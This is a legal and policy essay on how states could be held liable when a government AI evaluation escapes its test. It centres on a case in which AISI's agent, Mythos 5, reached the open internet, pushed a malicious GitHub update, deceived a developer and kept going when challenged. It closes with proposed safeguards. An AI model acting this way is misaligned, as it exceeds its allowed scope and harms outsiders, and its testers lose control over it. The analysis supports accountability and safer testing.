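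Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from a French citizen, failed, and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means it gave them. By the same reasoning, Britain would answer for a tester who connected an agent to the internet against AISI's rules.

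It is less clear that Article 7 covers an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions. According to the Commission's commentary, state conduct must always "involve some action or omission by a human being or group". Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, which describes work by the non-profit Partnership on AI, goes further and says that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. On that view, Britain could argue that no British official attacked anyone.

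The best answer is that the agents were instruments, like vehicles or missiles, and that the conduct that matters is that of the people who used them. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) applies this reasoning to a fully autonomous weapon that guards a military base, mistakes fleeing villagers for attackers and fires without human approval. It concludes that the state is responsible because its commander chose to deploy the weapon. AISI's staff likewise started the agents, gave them an attack to carry out and left the internet connection open. A claim based on those human decisions does not need to attribute the agents' own decisions to the state.

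Some lawyers would also attribute the agent's own acts to the state. Pacholska suggested treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state in the legal sense, but accepted that this would be new law. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the existing rules might be read to allow this. It points out that an act which must "involve" a human being need not consist entirely of human conduct, and that an AI agent depends completely on the state that supplies its instructions and computing power.

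The paper also relies on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its control. The ability to stop an operation is one sign of control, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the Commission's commentary excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control. Britain would describe the attack on GitHub that way, so the claim is safer if it rests on what AISI's staff did.

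The agents' autonomy therefore does not prevent their conduct from being attributed to the government, but it makes the next step harder. If the relevant conduct is the testers', then the relevant intentions are also theirs, and the testers meant the agents to attack only a simulated network.

### Sovereignty in cyberspace

International law has no general requirement of fault. According to the Commission's commentary, a state's intention or carelessness matters only if the rule it allegedly broke requires it. A claim could therefore succeed or fail depending on which rule the claimant state invokes.

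A rule against violating another state's sovereignty would help victims most, because their governments might not have to prove that anyone was careless. Britain denies that such a rule exists for cyberspace. In a speech in May 2018, Jeremy Wright, then the attorney general, accepted that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but said that it does not separately prohibit cyber operations. The government repeated this position in 2021. On the British view, an operation that damages a computer in Berlin is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on using force.

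Germany took the opposite position in a March 2021 paper that described sovereignty as a legal norm in its own right. In the German view, another state's cyber operation can violate that norm by causing physical effects or impairing how systems function in Germany, unless the effects are negligible. Most governments that have published an opinion, including France and the members of the African Union, agree that sovereignty is a rule, but they disagree about how much harm violates it.

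Britain can point out that states constantly enter each other's networks to spy and seldom call it illegal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every intrusion violates sovereignty. But sovereignty has long been a binding rule on land and at sea. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when the Royal Navy swept mines in Albanian waters without permission, although the operation harmed nobody. It is hard to see why damage done through a computer network should be entirely exempt, so Germany seems to have the better argument on principle.

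That would not guarantee success in the working example. The malicious code destroyed the freelancer's files and damaged some hardware beyond repair, which is clearly a functional impairment. Britain could still say that a loss of €40,000 to one person is negligible between states, and Germany's own paper gives no figure for what counts as negligible.

Britain might also call the attack an unforeseeable accident. Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with a duty (*force majeure*). Nothing made it impossible for AISI to keep its agents off the open internet, and it was already restricting access in its other evaluations. Even if the plea succeeded, Britain might still have to pay for material losses, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

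In the reversed example, the American centre at NIST runs the test and a British firm loses its files. Britain could hardly accuse the United States of breaking the rule on sovereignty, because Britain has said for years that there is no such rule.

### Intervention and due diligence

Britain does accept that the rule against intervention applies in cyberspace, but that rule does not fit an accident. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice described unlawful intervention as coercion over matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. AISI's agent was trying to get into a cyber range, not to change anything Germany or the United States did. The ban on using force is no more promising, because a few broken computers do not resemble the effects of a conventional military attack. Several governments use that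 comparison to assess cyber operations, as Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, noted in March 2026.

Due diligence fits better because it concerns carelessness. It generally requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. The *Corfu Channel* case is again the usual starting point. Two British destroyers struck mines off Albania, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farms and forests in Washington State.

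Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. Germany accepts that it is. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule, and the United States has not accepted one either. *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the legal scholar Talita Dias, who found that most states that have commented think the duty applies to harm both online and offline.

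The type of harm could also matter. Another set of International Law Commission articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities covers only cross-border harm that the activities cause "through their physical consequences". Damage to the machines that the code left beyond repair might qualify, but the loss of deleted files would be harder to include. As in the courts, hardware is the easiest loss to claim for, but it is the smallest part of the total.

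The Albanian case suggests a separate duty to warn. If AISI had discovered the malicious update and said nothing while people kept installing it, Germany would have a much stronger complaint. In July AISI declared an incident the same day and worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with.

### The standard of care for AI errors

No treaty specifies how careful a state must be when it runs an AI agent. Due diligence is a duty to make a reasonable effort, so harm alone does not prove a breach. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said the standard can change with new knowledge and is stricter for riskier activities. A precaution that was optional in 2024 could therefore be compulsory by 2026.

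Marques argues that the legal standard should be what the state could reasonably have foreseen when it deployed the system. If it did so without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, harm from the system's predictable behaviour should count as foreseeable. This seems sensible because it relies on facts that anyone can check, such as whether the operator limited the model's network access, rather than on what the model "intended", which nobody can reliably reconstruct.

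The contrary argument comes from the law of war, the focus of much of the writing on AI errors. In another version of Pacholska's example, human sentries confirm that the approaching villagers look hostile, and the commander authorises the weapon to fire. Pacholska thinks an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind may not violate the ban on attacking civilians. But if the weapon fires without any check, the state has not done everything feasible to verify the target and does break the law.

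AISI's test looks more like the version without a check. No person reviewed the agent's choice of target, and there was no monitoring that could have caught it sooner. Unlike a commander under threat, who may have seconds to decide, AISI had months to think about internet access, so its mistake is harder to excuse. AISI could reply, as it said in its statement, that such settings were common practice, and an international court might be reluctant to find that a whole field had been acting unreasonably. By the end of July, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed attacks on real systems during their own tests. A state that ran a similar test after that would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

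### Full reparation

If Britain had broken a duty, Article 31 would require it to make full reparation, which for these victims would mostly mean compensation. Under Article 36, compensation covers "any financially assessable damage", including proven lost profits. These rules don't exclude pure economic loss or limit claims to tangible property. In principle, the claims would be for the full $250,000 and €40,000, far more than either victim could be sure of recovering in an English court.

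The states could also ask for interest and for assurances that AISI would not repeat the mistake, but not for punitive damages. Under Article 39, compensation can be lower if the victim's own negligence, such as the firm's failure to keep backups, contributed to the loss.

After a joint test, the victims' governments could have claims against more than one state. If Britain and Japan had both breached their duties in the test, Article 47 would let Germany claim against either or both, provided it did not recover more than the loss.

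### Taking up a national's claim

In diplomatic protection, a state takes up an injured national's claim against another state. The claim then legally belongs to the state bringing it. Article 44 sets two conditions, and the International Law Commission set out the details in further draft articles in 2006.

The claimant state must first show that the victim is its national, not just a resident, and normally that the victim held that nationality from the date of the injury until the state presented the claim. A company's nationality generally depends on where it is incorporated. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice refused to hear Belgium's claim on behalf of the mostly Belgian shareholders of a company incorporated in Canada. The Texas firm would count as American even if all its shareholders were foreign.

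The victim must also have tried any available and effective remedy in the courts of the state responsible. For the freelancer, that seems to mean suing in London first. However, the 2006 draft articles make an exception for people who had no relevant connection with that state when they were injured. The exception was meant for cases such as cross-border pollution, and it fits someone in Germany who installed a routine software update. Britain could object that the draft articles are not a treaty and that British courts are open to foreigners. The freelancer would be wise not to let the English deadlines pass while waiting for the German government to act, because a missed deadline could give Britain a reason to reject the diplomatic claim too.

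The British firm in the reversed example would have less trouble meeting this condition. American law bars its claim against the US government because the injury happened abroad, so the firm has no effective remedy to try there. When a state bars foreign victims from suing it in its own courts, their governments can bring claims against it sooner.

Even if a victim meets both conditions, international law does not oblige the government to act. The court in *Barcelona Traction* said that the state alone decides whether to grant protection, to what extent, and when to stop. National law can limit this discretion slightly. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has recognised a duty to protect Germans against foreign states but leaves the government wide discretion over how to do it. In *Abbasi* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that judges could intervene if the Foreign Office refused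 help irrationally or went back on its stated policy, but it rejected the claim, which concerned a British detainee at Guantanamo Bay.

Any compensation also formally belongs to the state. The 2006 draft articles recommend, but do not require, that governments consult victims and pass on what they recover, after deducting reasonable costs.

### Payment without proven fault

Governments often pay for accidents abroad without settling who was legally in the wrong. The closest precedents involve a satellite, a weapons test and an airliner.

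On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost nearly C$14 million, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, the extra spending the accident had caused, and left out what it would have paid for the same staff and equipment anyway.

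Canada had an unusually strong legal case. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground, so Canada did not need to prove carelessness. The convention also lets a government bring a claim without anyone first having to sue in the other state's courts. Canada also argued that the satellite's intrusion had violated its sovereignty, even though the Soviet Union had not meant it to land there. Germany could make much the same argument about AISI's agent.

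The two governments met three times to negotiate, starting about a year after Canada presented its claim. The Canadian ambassador and a Soviet deputy foreign minister signed the settlement in Moscow on 2 April 1981 (JAXA, *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1981). The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost. The text describes the payment as "full and final settlement" of all matters connected with the satellite's disintegration (Government of Canada, 1981). The article that sets the payment does not admit liability, and the International Law Commission classes the payment as ex gratia.

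The American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954 is closer to AISI's situation because it was also a government test that went further than its designers expected. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. Japan also had to destroy contaminated tuna, and fish prices collapsed.

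On 4 January 1955 the United States offered Japan $2 million ex gratia, "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japan accepted the money to settle all its claims over the 1954 tests, although Japanese estimates of the losses were several times higher. The Japanese government received the money and divided it between the crew and the fishing industry. The process took ten months, compared with more than three years for Cosmos 954. The United States badly wanted to calm public anger in Japan, an important ally.

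In July 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two states settled in 1996 before the court ruled.

| Incident | Claim | Payment | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | C$6,041,174.70 | C$3 million in 1981 | Canada relied on the Space Liability Convention and general international law, but the payment was ex gratia |
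| Bikini test, 1954 | Japanese estimates several times the payment | $2 million in 1955 | Ex gratia, with liability left open |
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Compensation in an amount for the court to decide | $61.8 million in 1996 for the Iranian victims' families | Iran relied on aviation treaties, but the payment was ex gratia |

These payments are weak evidence of what the law requires. Pacholska points out that states compensate for obvious violations in the same ex gratia form as for lawful accidents, so the form of a payment doesn't reveal whether the state broke a rule. The payments do show that a strong legal basis is neither necessary nor enough for full payment. Japan had no treaty like the one Canada relied on and still got a quick settlement, while Canada accepted half of what it had claimed.

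No treaty makes states strictly liable for their AI agents, and Britain has no standing compensation fund for such accidents. A British department can still make an ex gratia payment to a foreigner under ordinary Treasury rules, though unusual payments need the Treasury's approval. The department could pay at an embassy's request, without either government making a formal legal claim.

### The German and American claims in practice

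Germany would have the stronger legal position in the working example. Britain has admitted running the July test, so attribution should not be difficult. Germany has already taken the position that sovereignty and due diligence are binding rules in cyberspace. It could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, because both countries have accepted the court's jurisdiction in broad terms.

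A German government that wanted to establish its view of sovereignty might even find the case attractive, because states nearly always deny cyber operations and rarely publish a report on an incident they caused, as the responsible government did here. But a case at the court takes years and costs far more than €40,000, and Germany might lose if the court considered the damage negligible. Germany would also be suing a close partner over safety research that it benefits from. The German embassy seems much more likely to write to the Cabinet Office asking it to pay the freelancer.

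The United States would have a weaker claim on behalf of the Texas firm, partly because of its own past decisions. In 2020 the Pentagon's chief lawyer said that not every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace breaks international law, and that this view had something in common with Britain's. To win $250,000 for the firm, Washington might have to argue for a rule that would restrict its own intelligence agencies and the American centre's tests. It also could not take Britain to the International Court of Justice without Britain's agreement, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

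The US government can get a British minister's attention without a legal claim. For example, it can ask American developers to withhold new models from AISI, as it did in September. But it would probably save such pressure for something more important than one firm's files.

Governments do sometimes take up small losses between allies. The *Trail Smelter* dispute began with complaints from farmers, and Canada eventually paid the United States $350,000 under an agreement and another $78,000 under the tribunal's award. But the fumes had drifted across the border for years and affected a whole valley. Local politicians therefore had a reason to keep complaining that they would not have on behalf of one freelancer and one firm.

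Their prospects would improve if the same update had harmed many others. Ten thousand firms with the Texas firm's losses would have a combined claim of $2.5 billion, which no American administration could easily ignore. Victims who want their government to act should find each other early and present their losses together, with proof of nationality and a record of any attempt to claim in Britain.

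## Learning from earlier state-run hacking and security research

No court or government appears to have decided a claim by someone abroad harmed by a government's AI test. The nearest precedents are operations in which police forces, public institutes and universities entered strangers' computers or deceived people online. Most of these bodies eventually acknowledged what they had done, unlike Britain with the hacking of Belgacom, so we can see what permission they had and how well it protected them when someone objected.

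### Permission from parliament in Japan

In October 2016, malware called Mirai took over large numbers of routers, cameras and other badly protected devices and used them to flood servers with traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites temporarily unavailable. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute, could have looked for vulnerable devices in Japan by trying easily guessed passwords, but this was probably a crime. The Nation's *Cybercrime measures aim to weed out 'rogue IoT'* explained that Japanese law punished anyone who entered another person's password without permission, even for research. It was unclear whether the law covered default passwords that manufacturers had made public.

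The Japanese parliament amended NICT's founding statute to allow such logins for five years from November 2018, and NICT started the NOTICE project the following February. *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025) describes how the project works. NICT's software contacts internet addresses in Japan and uses each reply to identify the kind of device. If the device asks for a password, the software tries a list of obvious ones. When one works, NICT gives the address and the time to the owner's internet provider, which warns the owner.

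NICT needs the communications minister's approval for a detailed plan. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構法附則第８条第２項に規定する業務の実施に関する計画の変更について*, an early plan named the staff who could work on the logins, listed the passwords and limited the targets to customers of participating providers. NICT also published the 41 addresses its login attempts came from, so anyone who noticed a strange attempt could check whether it was official.

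These controls are less strict than they look. In September 2020 NICT asked to expand its list of username and password combinations from about 100 to about 600. The ministry treated this as a minor change and approved it in nine days without consulting its advisory council. It took more care over a recent extension. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構法第18条第５項に規定する特定アクセス行為等実施計画の変更の認可について* (2026), it consulted the industry ministry and the commission that oversees the police before asking the council to approve logins until March 2031.

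NOTICE seems to have caused no serious harm. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reviewed the next plan in *国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構法第１８条第２項に規定する特定アクセス行為等実施計画の認可について* (2024) and found that NICT had carried out the work without lapses since 2019, although the ministry was judging its own project. Eto and Kasama report that the number of devices NICT flagged through two common login methods fell by about 32 per cent between December 2020 and December 2023. That figure probably makes the project look more effective than it was, because the count starts at its peak, soon after NICT lengthened the password list.

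The project also avoided most questions of foreign law. NICT's *National Cyber Observation Center* says it scans only addresses allocated to Japan, so the parliament that authorised the logins generally also had authority over the devices. The British Parliament could pass a statute covering AISI's tests, but it would have no such authority over computers in Texas. NICT's permission is also narrow. It allows NICT to try passwords, but would not cover its software wiping a camera's memory after logging in.

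### Police operations that reached other countries

In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen, a website for sharing images of child sexual abuse, and kept it running from 20 February to 4 March, according to The Washington Times (2016). Visitors connected through Tor, the network that AISI's agents later used to send out data, so the FBI could not tell who or where they were. When a visitor logged in, the site sent code that made their computer report its real internet address. A magistrate judge in Virginia had approved all of this with one warrant.

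A public defender said in court that the FBI had hacked into about 8,700 computers, Silicon UK reported. According to EFF, the computers were in 120 countries. Shaikh reported in *When FBI Went on a Blind Hacking Spree* that these included Russia, Iran and China.

American defendants challenged the warrant partly because it allowed searches across district lines within the United States. Federal rules then generally let magistrates approve searches only in their own district. A Minnesota judge held the warrant invalid for that reason and because it did not identify its targets precisely enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge Invalidates FBI Mass Hacking Warrant Over Jurisdiction, Particularity Issues*. Other judges sided with the FBI. In the case of Alex Levin, a Massachusetts man, the trial judge excluded the evidence, but in 2017 a federal appeals court allowed it because the FBI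 had relied on the warrant in good faith.

People abroad had fewer legal arguments available. A judge had already held in the case of Ivanov's partner Gorshkov that the American ban on unreasonable searches did not protect a foreigner's computers in another country. Other governments do not appear to have demanded compensation for the Playpen searches. Many had reason to welcome the searches, because the FBI gave foreign police leads and later counted more than 500 arrests outside the United States.

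The main legal change came in December 2016, when a new federal rule allowed magistrates to approve remote searches outside their district if someone had used technology to hide a computer's location. When the Justice Department proposed the rule, it said the rule did not purport to authorise searches abroad. But investigators need such a warrant because they do not know where the computer is, so they may learn only after searching it that it was in another country. AISI's testers also could not have known in advance which country an agent would reach.

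European police have also changed software on foreign computers to help the owners. The Hacker News (2019) reported on an operation against Retadup, malware that mostly used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency for criminals. Avast, a Czech antivirus company, found a flaw that let whoever controlled Retadup's server tell the malware to delete itself, without running extra code on victims' computers. The server was near Paris, so Avast contacted the French gendarmerie in March 2019. Avast had to wait until July for a prosecutor's approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Avast Commandeers Cryptomining Botnet With 850,000 Systems*. The police then replaced the server with their own and removed the malware from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America.

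A French prosecutor has no obvious authority over a computer in Latin America. IBTimes UK's *French police hijack botnet, kill 850,000 malwares remotely* noted that the police had no legal authority in many of the places they reached, and InCyber's *A release of digital hostages* reported that specialists had asked which country's law applied. France's best answer is that the infected computers contacted a server in France, which sent back a response the malware already recognised. That makes the operation less intrusive, but the response still changed what was on computers abroad. If it had caused damage, the owners would have cared more about that than about which machine made contact first.

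The operation against Emotet, malware that criminals used to deliver other malware, went further, because police sent their own file to victims' computers. The Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says that foreign police, working with the FBI, had gained lawful access to Emotet's servers and identified about 1.6 million apparently infected computers. More than 45,000 of them seemed to be in the United States. In January 2021 police in several countries took over the servers, and Germany's federal police began distributing a file that would uninstall Emotet on 25 April. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) warned that the file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, so owners could wrongly assume their computers were safe.

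Europol helped coordinate the January operation against Emotet but said it was not involved in uninstalling the malware, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* points to a US affidavit stressing that foreign officials, not FBI agents, had replaced the malware on the server. If the replacement file had disabled computers at a Texas hospital, the hospital would therefore probably have had to claim against Germany. A US court would likely have dismissed that claim on grounds of sovereign immunity, because policing is a sovereign act.

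### Research on people who had not agreed

Universities have run experiments on outsiders that look more like the July incident. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota, a public university, wanted to know whether the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software would notice deliberately flawed code. They used two false identities to send five changes to the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. They meant to fix a small problem while introducing a worse one. Mythos 5 used much the same trick in July 2026.

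The Minnesota researchers had not asked their university's ethics board for approval before starting. In December 2020 they explained that they had thought they were studying a process for checking code, not human beings. The board later reviewed the project, agreed that it was not research on human subjects, and exempted it. It overlooked the people who had to read the code, decide whether to trust its authors and, later, check what else the university had sent them.

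The developers could respond by refusing the university's contributions, and in April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, did so after receiving more suspicious changes. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reported that the university's researchers had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. Developers then had to recheck the university's work. They found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

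The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) called the project "inappropriately designed". The Linux advisory board recommended an internal review process for submitted changes and a guide to good practice for researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. The developers do not appear to have received any money for the extra work.

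An earlier project at Carnegie Mellon University affected people who were much harder to identify. Between January and July 2014, researchers at its Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre that works for the US government, exploited a flaw in Tor to uncover users' real internet addresses. Cryptography Engineering's *Why the Tor attack matters* (2015) notes that the attack closely resembled a conference talk that two Carnegie Mellon researchers had proposed and then withdrawn.

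The Tor Project, which maintains the software, accused the university of taking $1 million from the FBI to carry out the attack. The university denied this. In the prosecution of Brian Farrell, an alleged staff member of an online drug market, a judge later wrote that the Defense Department had funded the research and law enforcement had then subpoenaed the results. Motherboard's *Carnegie Mellon University Attacked Tor, Was Subpoenaed by Feds* quoted the court order. The Tor Project removed the researchers' computers from its network and fixed the flaw, but nobody appears to have compensated Tor's users.

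The Tor Project said it had seen no sign that the university's ethics board had reviewed the work. Even if it had, the board might have considered only how the researchers would use the addresses, not what police could do with them. Similarly, if an AI agent copied a stranger's messages to a testing institute during a test, a prosecutor could try to obtain them even if the institute had no interest in them.

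The University of Zurich, another public university, did have an ethics committee look at its project beforehand. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, according to The Decoder. Some accounts pretended to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The other users did not know they were taking part in an experiment or talking to software.

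The university told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had warned the researchers the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not legally binding. The committee had advised them to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but they broke the forum's rules and told its moderators only afterwards. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers defended this by saying the subject was important to society. The moderators complained that the researchers had switched to arguments tailored to each user without going back to the committee.

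The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers told the model that users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented, but an ethics committee that reads a research plan and not the prompts could miss such a false claim. AISI left out a warning about outsiders but does not seem to have lied to its agents about them. In both cases, the wording of a prompt affected people who never saw it.

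After the experiment became public, the committee formally warned the project's leader but judged the risks minimal and did not ask the researchers to withhold the results. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that it was among the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. Her judgment differed from the committee's partly because they measured harm differently. Nobody is known to have lost money, but people had discussed personal beliefs with accounts whose traumatic experiences were invented. Reddit banned the accounts and made formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university's committee also planned stricter reviews and more coordination with online communities. The users do not appear to have received compensation.

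### Permission from the wrong part of government

Testers can also get into trouble when one public body gives permission and another objects. In 2019 Iowa's state courts hired the security company Coalfire to test their defences. On 11 September two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night. The courts had authorised the test in writing, and its rules allowed lockpicking if it caused no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*.

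DeMercurio and Wynn set off an alarm and waited for the police. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, their lawyer, Diaz (2026), says six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. Leonard, the county sheriff, had them arrested anyway, because the county owned the building and he did not accept that the state courts could authorise a break-in there. They spent about 20 hours in jail and faced burglary charges, which prosecutors later reduced to trespassing.

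The state courts did not fully support the testers they had hired. The courts said they "did not intend, or anticipate" a forced entry, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. A week after the arrests, the court administration issued a statement, reproduced in Security Boulevard's *The beans shall we say have been spilt* (2019), that described such testing as a professional simulation of real attacks but said the administration and Coalfire had interpreted their agreement differently. Iowa's chief justice, Mark Cady, later admitted to state senators that the courts had made mistakes. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges in January 2020.

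DeMercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, the county agreed to pay them $600,000. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they said the settlement confirmed that their work had been authorised. The size of the payment suggests the county saw a real risk of losing, but a settlement does not decide whether the state courts could permit someone to enter a county building.

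AISI's testers would be in a weaker position than the Iowa testers if their agent damaged the Texas firm's computers in Dallas County. The Iowa testers at least had written permission from a public body that used the building, while nobody with authority over the firm's computers had given AISI permission to enter them. The Iowa case is also a warning to contractors that run tests for governments, because a client may interpret its own instructions more narrowly after something goes wrong.

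### Which safeguards made a difference

The table compares the safeguards that were in place when each operation began and what the people affected learned about it.

| Operation | Permission | Territorial limit | Ethics review beforehand | Notice to people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTICE | Statute and approved plan | Addresses allocated to Japan | None known, but a ministry and advisory council reviewed the plan | Public campaign, then warnings to owners of weak devices |
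| Playpen | One US warrant | None in practice | None known | None before the search |
| Retadup | French prosecutor's approval | Server in France, but no limit on infected computers | None known | Public announcement afterwards |
| Emotet | Lawful access to servers, according to the US Justice Department | No effective limit on infected computers | None known | Some warnings through hosting companies |
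| Minnesota | No consent from Linux developers | None | None | After the experiment |
| Carnegie Mellon | Defense Department funding, but no consent from Tor users | None | None known | None known |
| Zurich | No consent from Reddit users | None | Advice that was not binding | Moderators told afterwards |
| Iowa | Contract with state courts | Five agreed locations | None known | County not told in advance |

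Statutory power made the clearest difference in Japan. It settled in advance whether NICT's staff were committing a crime, and it required a written plan of what they would do. But it worked well partly because NICT stayed in Japan. In the police operations, one country gave permission but many of the computers were in others, and foreign governments still seem to have raised few objections. That is only weak evidence that the operations were lawful, because governments had little reason to object to police catching child abusers or removing malware for free. They might react differently if a safety test wiped a hospital's records.

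Ethics review made less difference than the reactions of people who controlled something the researchers needed. Linux maintainers could refuse code from a whole university, and Reddit could ban accounts and threaten to sue. Tor's users had no similar leverage because they were scattered and anonymous. The freelancer in the working example would be in much the same position.

Notifying people can limit harm even when their consent isn't required. Owners who hear from their provider about a weak password can change it, and a county sheriff who knows about a test is less likely to arrest the testers. But an institute can give advance notice only to people it expects to affect. AISI could not have warned the two software developers before the test, although it could warn them once it discovered the attack.

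No one whose computer was entered or who was deceived in these operations is known to have been compensated. The only large payment went to the Iowa testers, for what the county had done to them. When government accidents have led to compensation for damage abroad, as with the Bikini test and the crash of Cosmos 954, the states negotiated it afterwards. The earlier hacking and research cases are therefore useful for learning how to prevent disputes, but they offer very little guidance on how a victim could recover €40,000.

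### Where autonomous agents differ

In most of the earlier operations, people decided fairly precisely what their software would do. NICT's program tried listed passwords, the FBI's code collected particular information, and the French server's response made Retadup delete itself. Officials could review and test these steps in advance. AISI, by contrast, chose the task and the tools but left the agent to work out a method. A plan like NICT's could still limit which addresses an agent could reach, but it could not list everything the agent might write to a software developer or every way it might combine harmless tools into an attack.

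The earlier operators also chose their targets, or at least the type of target. The FBI's code went to people who logged in to Playpen, while the clean-up software went to computers that already had the malware. Targeting some of them could still be unlawful, but a judge or prosecutor could consider the group before approving the operation. Mythos 5 came across its targets by chance. No warrant or statute could have sensibly described them beforehand without letting AISI enter almost anyone's computer.

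People were also better able to stop than Mythos 5 was. DeMercurio and Wynn waited for the police and could explain who had sent them. The Zurich researchers said a member of their team had checked every AI-written comment before posting it. That makes them more responsible for the lies, but it also means they could have stopped each comment. Mythos 5 kept going when Demir challenged it, and the people running it did not know about the argument.

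In Minnesota and Zurich, deceiving strangers was part of the research plan, so a careful ethics reviewer could have objected to it. AISI planned to attack a simulated network, which it was entitled to do. An ethics committee that asked only whether the experiment involved human subjects could have answered as Minnesota's board did and approved the test. To notice the danger to the developers on GitHub, it would have had to ask where the agents could go if they departed from the plan.

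## Designing an accountable testing regime

Rules for offensive AI tests should start from what the agents could reach, because a reviewer who asks only what the agents are supposed to do will miss the danger to outsiders. The rules should also settle in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Britain could do much of this by ministerial letter, which is how Kyle gave AISI its current charter, but some of it needs an Act of Parliament.

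### Authority and approval

The charter should let the institute attack only systems that it owns or whose owners have agreed. It should not also excuse accidental intrusions, even though Japan's parliament made a similar exception to let NICT try passwords on strangers' devices. Excusing them would not change the law in Texas or Germany, and in Britain it could defeat victims' negligence claims.

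A new Act would do more good by filling two gaps in the Crown Proceedings Act. It could make the Crown directly liable for a badly organised test, so that a victim would not have to identify a particular official who was careless. It could also treat an AI agent's actions during a test as those of the institute's staff, which would let a victim sue over the attack itself.

One named official from outside the testing team should approve each test in writing, recording what the agent could reach, what might go wrong and why the precautions are good enough. The approval should expire after a few months, or sooner if the institute wants to test a more capable model. With an expiry date, someone at AISI would have had to reconsider open internet access earlier.

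European financial regulators already supervise a risky kind of hacking test in a similar way. Under Article 26 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, authorities select financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Skilled hackers imitate real attackers and attack the live systems the firm depends on. The firm proposes the exact scope, and the authority must validate it. The firm must also control the risk of damage to itself, its counterparts and the financial sector.

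DORA's rules are designed for tests that the target knows about in advance, at least at senior level, and can prepare for. They give no right to compensation to a stranger whose computer the testers damage by mistake. But an institute could easily copy DORA's separation between the people who run a test and the authority that validates its scope.

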